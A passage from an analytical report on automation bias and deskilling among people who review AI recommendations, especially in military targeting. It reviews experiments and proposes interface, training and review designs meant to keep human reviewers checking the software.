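The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, or the later patients may have had fewer of them. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who could wait may have been healthier than those seen earlier. The later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and adenomas become more common with age. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas, which should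 have raised detection.

With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was only 25.3%. A separate randomised trial found that this software raises detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. The doctors may have fallen short because they were less sceptical of the software, or because their patients had fewer adenomas to find, so these examinations do not settle the question.

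Part of the decline may also be due to chance, if a few doctors had unusually high detection rates in the "before" period. At the centre with the highest initial rate, detection fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%, and the researchers accept that regression to the mean could explain the large drops at the best centres. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients, about 26 of them seen by the women.

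Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop in detection "points to a genuine change in behavior". Their paper concludes more cautiously, and more appropriately, that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

Even if the decline is real, it may reflect reduced attention rather than "deskilling". A doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. The records did not include how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the looking happens, so nobody can check whether they hurried. Switching the software off for a month would have helped separate the two explanations, since attention should recover within days, faster than a lost skill.

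For targeting, the study is most relevant to omission errors, which the aircraft experiments could not measure. An analyst used to Maven's yellow boxes may search the rest of an image less carefully and miss a family in the barn that the system did not mark. The Polish doctors may have lost the same habit of searching.

Jovchevski and colleagues note that heavy dependence on decision support can also stop people from developing expertise in the first place. An analyst who joins a targeting cell after the software arrives may never learn to tell a rocket transporter from a grain lorry without it. A study that measured only decline would miss this, because the analyst had no earlier skill to lose.

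### Deferring from the first session

People can also stop reasoning for themselves without months of exposure. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. They used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

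In a study described in Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article on "cognitive surrender", participants worked with an AI assistant that was sometimes faulty. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. It was more common among people who trusted AI more and among those who scored lower on reasoning ability or on enjoyment of effortful thinking.

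Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure and incentives. Time pressure made people less accurate, but an accurate assistant offset some of that loss. A faulty assistant lowered accuracy with or without time pressure, and incentives did not remove the effect. Extra time alone may therefore not be enough for a reviewer to correct a bad recommendation, but the experiment used short puzzles and cannot show what an analyst would do with an extra hour and a second source of intelligence.

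These experiments cannot measure gradual decline either. They do suggest that some users show so little independence after the first session that it could hardly decline further. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of the relevant rounds, so their independence could decline much more, and they would be a better group to study for this effect.

A reviewer who is unsure should also be able to say so, because that prompts a second look. The title of another recent paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is incentivized* (2026), states a finding that would matter in a targeting cell if it held for trained staff.

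### Failing to look and deferring after looking

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, an analyst wrongly confirms the "rocket store" label without opening the image that shows grain sacks. In the strong form, the analyst sees the sacks but defers to the software.

In an experiment cited as an example of weak bias, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no decision support. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

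In a study cited as an example of strong bias, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. They dropped their own view for the AI's in 67 of 560 estimates, which improved 29 and made 38 worse. Time pressure made the errors from harmful changes larger, but did not make such changes more frequent.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. This is their answer to sceptics who may say that strong bias is not bias, because a pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the program do well is sensible to defer to it. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring program had few gig workers in its data but defers to it about a gig worker anyway, citing its generally good record.

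The loan officer is a convincing case because he knew why the program might fail on that applicant. The pathologists are a less convincing case because even well-judged deference sometimes ends badly, and chance could explain the difference between 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones. Better evidence comes from a trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite. Among players who thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI advised them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

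The distinction also helps to show what is declining. If an analyst's attention is slipping, the system's logs should show that she opens the evidence less often, whereas if she is losing confidence in her own judgement, she should still open it but overrule the software less often.

Skill loss can even make deference the right choice. Suppose an analyst is right 90% of the time on her own, the software is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Under the formula used for the drone experiments, she has about a 69% chance of being right when they disagree. If a year of relying on the software cuts her own accuracy to 70%, that chance falls to about 37%, and she should now defer. Her reliance would be well calibrated and free of bias in either sense, but the force would have lost the independent check she was there to provide. A test that looked only for excessive trust would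 not detect this loss.

Jovchevski and colleagues limit both terms to cases where the person could reasonably have consulted the evidence. If the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's names had no time to verify them, they write, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. This fits the testimony that orders shortened the reviews in Gaza more than misplaced trust did, so those reviews are poor evidence that attention or skill declines gradually with use.

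### Whether moral judgement fades without practice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School argue that officers can lose the ability to weigh civilian harm much as they can lose a technical skill (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026). They base their argument on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. No rule can list in advance everything that might matter, so people acquire this ability by making decisions and reflecting on them.

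An officer who accepts a recommendation gets practice in deferring to the software. Ringquist and Thompson conclude that doing this routinely may make her a worse judge, even if the software improves every decision she makes. They call this moral deskilling. They do not oppose the software, and they think that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

In the warehouse case, an officer who has often worked through such decisions herself may think to ask who walks past the building in the morning. An officer who receives a low damage estimate and a suggested bomb has less to prompt that question, and after a year of such packages she may no longer think of it.

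This is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson offer no data, and they decline to say whether this decline happened to Israeli commanders. The argument also assumes that officers learned to judge well by approving strikes before the software arrived. Practice improves judgement when people learn the results of their decisions, and an officer who approves a strike often never learns who died. Repeated decisions could just as well harden officers, and those in Gaza who described a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths were making such decisions regularly.

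Software might also give officers more practice at moral judgement, if they spend the time it saves considering the people near a target instead of working on more targets. The tasks it takes over, such as counting lorries, do not teach officers how to weigh a family's lives against destroying a rocket store.

The people who live near the warehouse have a stake in whether the bomb falls, not in the officer's character. If software reduced civilian deaths, a force would need a very good reason to give that up so that its officers could practise. Ringquist and Thompson's best answer is the practical one that commanders will sometimes have to work without the software, and that somebody has to recognise when its recommendation is wrong. Their argument therefore depends on whether officers who have used such software for a year judge worse than those who have not, which nobody has established.

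Jovchevski and colleagues object to deference on moral grounds that apply even if attention and skill never decline. In their view, an operator who sees contrary evidence and still defers to the system fails her duty to exercise human judgement, even if she does it only once. They accept that deference can be reasonable when a system reliably outperforms people by a wide margin at something people cannot check in a reasonable time. Identifying a missile in its last seconds might qualify, but deciding whether a military gain justifies the expected deaths would not, because nobody has shown that a program can make that judgement better than a person.

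### A study that could measure the decline

The aircraft study and the Israeli experiment tested each person once. The study of 62 US cadets who worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months comes closer to testing the effect of months of use, but the cadets faced the dilemma about civilian deaths only at the end, so their answers cannot show whether those months had changed their judgement.

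A force could test its analysts before a new system arrives, and again after three, six and twelve months. It would measure skill by giving them imagery to analyse without the software. It would measure attention by giving them recommendations that included some known errors and recording which evidence they opened. It could then take the software away for a month and test them again.

The known errors would have to be rare, because frequent errors would keep the analysts alert and hide any decline. The study would therefore have to be large. Suppose that analysts catch 60% of wrong recommendations at the start and 45% after six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, researchers would need roughly 170 wrong recommendations in each round of tests. At an error rate of 1%, each round would require 17,000 recommendations, or 340 for each of 50 analysts. If each analyst reviewed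 20 a day, a round would take 17 working days.

Moral judgement is harder to score because there is no agreed answer. But researchers could give officers a target file with no recommendation and record whether they asked who lived nearby, noticed that an image was old, or proposed waiting. Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists could rate the officers' reasons without knowing which officers had been using the software.

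The study would also need a comparison group, since analysts' performance may change over a year for other reasons, such as fatigue, a new commander or a different kind of target. A force could create one by introducing the software in some units six months before others. The four Polish centres all introduced it within three weeks of each other, which is one reason nobody can tell how much of the fall in detection the software caused.

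## Interface designs meant to make reviewers think

A force that wants its analysts to keep checking AI recommendations can change how the interface presents them. Researchers have tried leaving the recommendation out, explaining it, delaying it, arguing against it and showing it only in some cases. A few studies simulated strikes, but most tested civilians on everyday tasks. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which designs to test in a targeting cell than for predicting how well they would work there.

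### Evidence or a recommended answer

Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked participants in a simulated air-defence task to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some received information about each aircraft's status, while others received a recommended identification. Both aids were sometimes wrong, and the mistakes hurt performance more among people who had the recommendation.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes how Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended this to a simulated ground battle. Participants looked at a map, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. The other versions ranked every pairing, showed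 the best three or showed only the best one. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate, and recommending a single best choice helped most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list. The fall was larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, probably because people had learned to expect good advice.

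Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that in high-risk settings, software should automate decisions only to a "moderate level" that leaves room for the user's own reasoning. The results support a stricter rule, because the ranked list misled people even though it kept every option on the screen. Showing a commander all the alternatives may not keep him from being misled if the software has ranked them.

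A plain list is not always the better choice, however. Let $p$ be the aid's accuracy, $g$ the accuracy that a recommendation adds when it is right, and $l$ the accuracy that it costs when it is wrong, both compared with the list. The recommendation gives better results overall when

$$pg > (1-p)l, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a right recommendation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, the aid has to be right more than about 86% of the time to improve accuracy overall. These figures are invented, and the loss from a wrong recommendation, $l$, probably grows as the aid improves, because people check it less. The formula also treats all mistakes alike. Rovira's participants chose among units that the map already marked as enemy, so a mistake could mean engaging a less dangerous enemy or using the wrong unit to do it, but not striking a civilian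 site.

A list of evidence also protects people from bad advice but does not help when the evidence itself is wrong. The "F-14" label that a crew member typed beside the airliner's track on the USS Vincennes was false information rather than a recommendation.

### Filtering missiles without ranking them

The US Navy faced this choice when it designed the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in one strike, and a controller who learned of a new target would have only minutes to pick a missile to send to it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should suggest which one.

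Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and were each given two problems on paper. A grid showed which missiles could reach a new target and how long the student had to decide. In one problem, the grid also had circles that ranked the three possible missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. Half of the students also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its ranking wrong.

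Students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking conflicted with the intelligence than when it was correct, yet they took no longer to decide, so the conflict apparently did not lead them to look again. But the intelligence itself may have made the problem harder, and Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish what caused the errors.

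They removed the ranking from their next prototype but kept the filter. The computer still discarded missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, because a controller could not search 128 missiles by hand and applying those rules took little judgement. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles could depend on something only the controller knew, such as a forecast that another target would soon appear.

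That distinction would help with options that a commander never sees. Software can safely discard aircraft that cannot reach a warehouse if its data are current. Discarding a bridge because it scores lower than the warehouse is a judgement about what matters in the campaign, and a commander may disagree with it.

Cummings and Guerlain also cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots without any, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that show the aircraft's condition unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Requiring perfect reliability is too strict if correct advice saves enough lives, but no targeting program comes close to it.

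### Explanations and threat meters

Designers often try to correct poor reliance on AI by having the system explain its recommendations. The Israeli personnel who grew less wary of software when they saw some of its sources may have judged the strikes better, or may only have felt reassured. Experiments where the right answer is known suggest that reassurance without better judgement is common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the pair more accurate.

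This happens because most explanations list reasons in favour, and a program can find such reasons for a wrong label too.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and also found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users but were often not enough to make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, so it covers only part of the evidence.

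Explanations can help when they make a mistake easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people in which an AI suggested the way out of a maze. People relied less on wrong suggestions when an explanation made checking them much easier than solving the maze themselves. In the warehouse case, a similar explanation would open the video at the minute when men unloaded the lorries, so the analyst could see whether they were carrying sacks. Telling her that the building is "similar to known rocket stores" would leave her with as much checking to do as before.

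Romeo and Conti report that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify, and that people who put more effort into verification become less complacent. A designer should therefore make the output easy to verify while making it difficult for reviewers to skip verification.

Another common design shows how sure the software is. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this on 36 US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide from the pattern whether it was friend or enemy while also watching nearby windows for civilians. In one condition the figure had only a box around it. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box filled up as the software's estimate of the threat rose.

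The meters made little difference to the overall error rate, but they seem to have reduced soldiers' useful caution about calling a figure an enemy. With the plain box, when a figure's camouflage was clearly one side's or the other's, soldiers were wrong less often when they called it an enemy than when they called it a friend. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to training against friendly fire. With a meter, it disappeared for distant figures. About 18% of "enemy" answers about such figures were wrong with the box alone, compared with about 33% with the dots. The ranges of uncertainty overlap (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%), so the size of the change is doubtful.

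Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average. A programming error spoiled the comparison of response times, so the experiment cannot show whether reading the meters slowed them down. An analyst has far more time, but she too may rely most heavily on a score of 0.87 when the image is poor, which is when her own caution would be most useful.

### Answering first, waiting and asking

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user reason before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar but lower-carbohydrate one. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

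These steps reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A force that lets analysts choose their interface may therefore end up with the design that reduces overreliance least. The steps also benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

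Later research on professionals is less favourable to answering first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so the step may have made them more stubborn without improving their judgement. Targeting reviewers who responded the same way would approve fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not lengthen the task, which suggests that the usual objection about delay is weaker for this step than for others.

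The experiments on drones and aircraft already required every participant to answer before seeing the advice. Many still gave up correct answers when the advice was wrong, although the cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Neither task had a group that saw the advice at the start, so it is unknown whether answering first helped any of them resist wrong advice.

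A small experiment on strike planning shows a different weakness in advice on request. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students, match missiles to missions on a computer. Participants could do it by hand or press a button for an automatic plan, which met the firm requirements but was usually not the best available. In one scenario they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

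Time pressure doubled the odds that people would use the automation (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Their overall performance did not change significantly, perhaps because the automation made up for the lost time. The best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the automatic plan and then changed one pair of missiles by hand. Others refused to use the automation at all because they disliked an unfamiliar algorithm. Several said afterwards that they had been under too much pressure to think of using it.

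An analyst with the same button would probably press it most often when she had the least time to check the result. But a commander could use a record of when people press it to see where the workload has become too heavy for independent review.

### Evidence against the recommendation

An interface can also show the user arguments against its own recommendation, or show a question instead of an answer. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate arguments against an AI's recommendation while groups discussed it. They found some evidence that this helped the groups judge when to rely on the AI.

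Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Questions that pointed people towards the flaw helped them detect bad arguments more than explanations did. But the AI in the experiment was always right. A question based on a mistake could mislead an analyst just as easily, and she might believe she had reached the conclusion herself.

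Counter-arguments are useful only if they are stronger against wrong recommendations than against right ones. Suppose that 90% of recommendations are right, and that the program finds a serious objection to 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. When an analyst sees a serious objection, the chance that the recommendation is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

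When the program finds no objection, the chance is about 96%. But a language model can write a fluent objection to almost anything. If it produces an equally convincing one every time, the chance stays at 90%, and the analyst learns either to doubt everything or to skip that part of the screen. A force should therefore test the objections on old cases with known answers before it shows them to reviewers.

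### Showing the AI's assessment only in some cases

If confident advice makes people stop thinking, a designer might hide the advice when the software is most confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this idea in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by paying online participants to classify statements as true or false. The AI gave each statement a calibrated probability $x$ of being true, so about 90% of the statements it rated at 0.9 were true. They measured $V(x)$, the share of statements people classified correctly after seeing $x$.

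The shape of $V$ determines whether vagueness helps. Suppose people get 65% right when they see a score of 0.5, 72% when they see 0.7 and 89% when they see 0.9. If half the statements have a score of 0.5 and half 0.9, showing the scores gives an average accuracy of 77%. A vague message that covers both groups leads readers to assume the average score, 0.7, and gives 72%. When $V$ curves upwards like this, showing the exact score always gives higher accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the real curve has this shape.

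The researchers then ran a second experiment to check this. When people decided every case, they were significantly more accurate if the screen always showed the AI's assessment than if it never did. A signal with only three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as exact probabilities. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too small to outweigh the value of the information. They also gave the AI's confident assessments too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

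This finding is evidence against hiding good advice, and it supports the studies in which people trust software too little. But it depends on the software's confidence scores being accurate, which fact-checkers can test against a database of true and false statements. A targeting force has more trouble testing this because it seldom learns what it hit and its opponents change their habits. If its software is right only 70% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.9, a reviewer who gives the score less weight than it seems to deserve may be protecting people.

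The best design in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. With this division, showing people the AI's assessment of the remaining cases made no detectable difference. A targeting force cannot simply copy this design, because the software would be deciding on strikes, and the ICRC holds that a person must make the legal judgement. Another obstacle is that the experiment counted both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

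### A redesigned targeting screen

Suppose the analyst reviewing the warehouse now has a simple screen showing a recent satellite image, the label "rocket store", the score of 0.87, the rank of fourteen out of sixty, and three reasons for the label. She can approve the target with one click, but to reject it she must fill in a box.

One design shows the reviewer the images and video before the software's label, score and rank. She records what she thinks the building is and how sure she is. This is harder on a real system than in an experiment, because she would see only buildings the software had selected and could guess its recommendation. The force could mix in ordinary buildings that the software did not select. Adding one for every four recommendations would increase her workload by a quarter, but her first answers would then give some indication of whether she can tell rocket stores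 from ordinary buildings. If she calls most of the ordinary farms rocket stores too, her approval of a recommended building means very little.

Next, every entry gets a date and a source. The satellite image is two days old, and the drone video is four days old. The claim that the armed group controls the building comes from an analyst's note written six years ago, and nobody has confirmed it since. The screen shows the note's age beside the claim, even when a newer image is added, to guard against the kind of outdated entry reported at Minab. The entry also shows whether two claims rest on the same source, so that the analyst doesn't count one phone intercept twice.

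The three reasons then go in a column headed "for", beside one headed "against". The second column lists the harvest, the fuel queue and the fact that the comparison with known rocket stores depends on four old images. It also lists searches that found nothing, such as a search of business listings and school registers, because without them an empty column could mean that nobody looked. Where possible, a different team or program should fill in the "against" column, since a program that has misclassified a farm as a rocket store may also fail to detect the evidence for a farm.

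A civilian-presence check follows. The old screen displayed "no civilians observed". The new one shows one of three results, which are people seen, no people seen during observation, or no observation, and lists the hours covered. The drone filmed the warehouse from one to five in the morning on two nights, but not during the day, when farm workers would be there. The analyst cannot mark the check as complete until she has either requested daytime video or stated why the force can do without it.

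Seeing the people at risk may also affect a reviewer's willingness to object. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which far more participants refused to give electric shocks when they could see the victim than when they could not. Cummings fears that a weapons interface can act as a "moral buffer" by keeping its victims remote. A drone image is much less vivid than a person in the same room, so we can only guess how far Milgram's result applies to targeting.

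The label and score appear only at this point, and the analyst can approve, reject, or ask for more observation. The rank is hidden until she has decided what the building is. She must write a reason for any choice. The old screen wrongly rewarded approval, because a doubtful analyst could save a minute by approving.

The best evidence for requiring reasons comes from a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), which Cummings describes. People who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer commission and omission errors with an automated aid, and performed better overall. However, typing a sentence that nobody reads is a weaker demand than having to account for one's actions. Cummings also notes that people feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, which is a reason to attach one person's name to each answer.

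The features differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Feature | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking during identification | Rovira's battle simulation; Cummings and Guerlain | Tested in simulated targeting, but for choosing units and missiles |
| First answer before the recommendation | Meal and X-ray experiments | Tested on other tasks, with mixed results |
| Ordinary buildings mixed in | None of these experiments | Conjecture |
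| Dates and origins | The old entry at Minab | Conjecture based on one failure |
| Evidence against | Devil's advocate and questioning experiments | Tested on other tasks |
| Civilian-presence check | Milgram, very indirectly | Conjecture |
| Reason for approval and rejection | Skitka's flight simulator | Related demand tested, not this form |

Even the tested features might work differently together. An analyst who has just committed to the answer "rocket store" may read the column of contrary evidence less openly than one who has not yet answered. A force could test this by having half of its analysts answer first and the other half read the contrary evidence first.

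### Routine clicks and the cost of delay

Reviewers may soon complete these steps automatically, the way people accept a website's terms without reading them. Hospitals have had this problem with prescription warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Overriding was often correct because many of the warnings were unimportant, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

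Reviewers are most likely to respond without thinking when a step asks for the same response every time. They will tick a box marked "I have checked for civilians" out of habit. The question "What is the weakest evidence for this target?" is harder to answer without opening the file, although analysts under pressure would develop stock phrases for that too. The force should look for identical sentences and for checks completed in two seconds. It should also remove any step that never changes a decision, because useless steps get people into the habit of hurrying through the rest.

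Delay is the more serious objection. In the earlier example, ten reviewers working twelve hours on 1,000 recommendations had 7.2 minutes for each. If they need all of that time and the new steps add three minutes, they will finish about 700. The force must then find about four more reviewers, approve fewer targets or accept that reviewers will rush their existing checks to fit in the new steps.

Whether the delay costs lives depends on the target. Let $e$ be the chance that a check stops a mistaken strike that would have killed $K$ civilians, and $d$ the chance that the enemy uses the extra minutes for an attack that kills $L$ people. Counting only these deaths, the check is worth making when

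$$eK > dL$$

If a check has a 5% chance of preventing a mistake that would kill eight civilians, it saves 0.4 lives on average. When the target is a launcher preparing to fire, a three-minute delay might add a 10% chance of an attack that kills ten people, or one expected death, so the force should skip the check. When the target is a warehouse the force has watched for four nights, the delay may add only a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack, or 0.01 expected deaths, so the force should do the check. This calculation leaves out real targets that the check wrongly stops the force from attacking, and it depends on an honest estimate of the risk from delay.

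Using a single screen for every target would therefore be a mistake. For urgent cases, a shorter version could keep the dates and the civilian-presence check, which software can largely fill in beforehand, and leave the written reason until afterwards. Staff might then call every case urgent. Boussemart and colleagues' participants relied on automation when new orders cut their time to 90 seconds, and a commander who sets a needless deadline would push analysts to do the same. The record of each urgent case should state what the enemy was expected to do in the next few minutes, so that someone can later compare this with what happened.

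## Training and organisation: how forces can keep reviewers able and willing to object

A screen can show an analyst that a claim about a warehouse is six years old, but she still has to know why its age matters and be willing to hold up a strike because of it. Training can teach her why it matters, but her willingness to object also depends on what her commander rewards and on who else in the force has the job of raising doubts.

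### Practising on the aid's mistakes

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. In their process-control simulation, 24 people worked with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly.

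More checking should reduce commission errors, since the people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who checked least. But better checking does not guarantee fewer of these errors, and the researchers concluded only that this training reduces complacency and may not remove it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, shows that the lesson can be narrow. Engineering students managed a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and proposed a repair. In training, some students saw the aid miss two faults out of ten, while the others saw it catch all ten, although the researchers had warned them that it might fail.

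In the test, the aid caught nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the rates were 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned students had by then also seen it miss one.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch for missed alarms but not for bad diagnoses. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped readings that would have exposed it. About a fifth had checked all the readings they needed and still followed it, so more checking alone would not have prevented their mistake. Only 23 students took part, so the percentages are rough.

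A targeting course would therefore need examples of both kinds of mistake. Trainees could work through old cases in which the software mislabelled a farm as a rocket store, and others in which it correctly identified a rocket store but failed to flag a family living next door. They would commit to a decision before learning what was there.

One course is unlikely to be enough. In another experiment, training produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during a three-hour test session a week later. People who had practised with an aid that missed faults were also very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses.

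Instructors can also show trainees too many software errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing an aid's failure affects users more than experiencing its reliable performance. If the software is wrong in a fifth of training cases but only one in a hundred real ones, trainees may learn to reject good warnings. The course should state the real error rate, if it is known, and include cases in which the software was right and most people would have been wrong.

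### Instructions and second reviewers

A simpler approach would be to order reviewers to check, or to add another reviewer. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment that tested both. Some 144 students flew a simple flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid gave them instructions and was wrong six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by checking the instruments.

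| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive, which made no difference. Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors.

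Skitka reports that teaching people about automation bias worked better than either of the other instructions. If the groups were of equal size, the published averages and spreads clearly support this only in the comparison with students who were told they could check. Chance could explain the difference from the remaining group, which averaged 3.31 against 2.59. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This experiment is compatible with that, since even the students taught about the bias followed 43% of the wrong directives. A fall from 64% to 43% would still be useful to a force, but the force would need to find out whether the effect lasts, because these students were taught just before they flew.

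The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. The second student also had a stack of multiplication problems to solve, which weakens this as evidence against second reviewers, but a second reviewer in a busy targeting cell has other work too. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone, possibly because each person relied on the others to watch.

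Two reviewers who see the same recommendation also tend to miss the same mistakes. Let $m$ be the share of wrong recommendations that each one misses, and $r$ the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that gets past both is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If each misses 40%, then 16% get past both when $r$ is 0, 28% when it is 0.5 and 40% when it is 1.

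Putting the two reviewers in separate rooms removes only some of the correlation between their judgements, because both have read the same label and summary, seen the same four images, and probably taken the same course. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has approved the warehouse, she has one more reason to approve it. A more independent reviewer would start from the raw video, without the software's label or the colleague's answer, and would consult a source the first reviewer had not used. This kind of review takes longer, so a force might reserve it for a random sample of targets and for those where the evidence is old or many civilians live nearby.

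### Planting false targets in live work

Airports repeat the lesson on the job with software known as threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it and presses the usual button, the machine displays a message that it was a test. It also displays a message if she misses it. Screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would, and supervisors learn which kinds each screener misses.

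The method measures performance on planted images well, but its effect on the detection of real bombs is much harder to establish because so few come through a checkpoint. The results from Bahner's students give some reason for optimism, since a single missed alarm during the test seems to have been enough to make the warned group watchful. Test images must also resemble the cases in which the software causes mistakes. In an experiment on cabin baggage, a system that looked for explosives sometimes marked the wrong part of a bag that contained a knife, and screeners then missed more knives than when it marked nothing. A targeting test would need images in which the software draws a box around a lorry while a family is at the other end of the frame.

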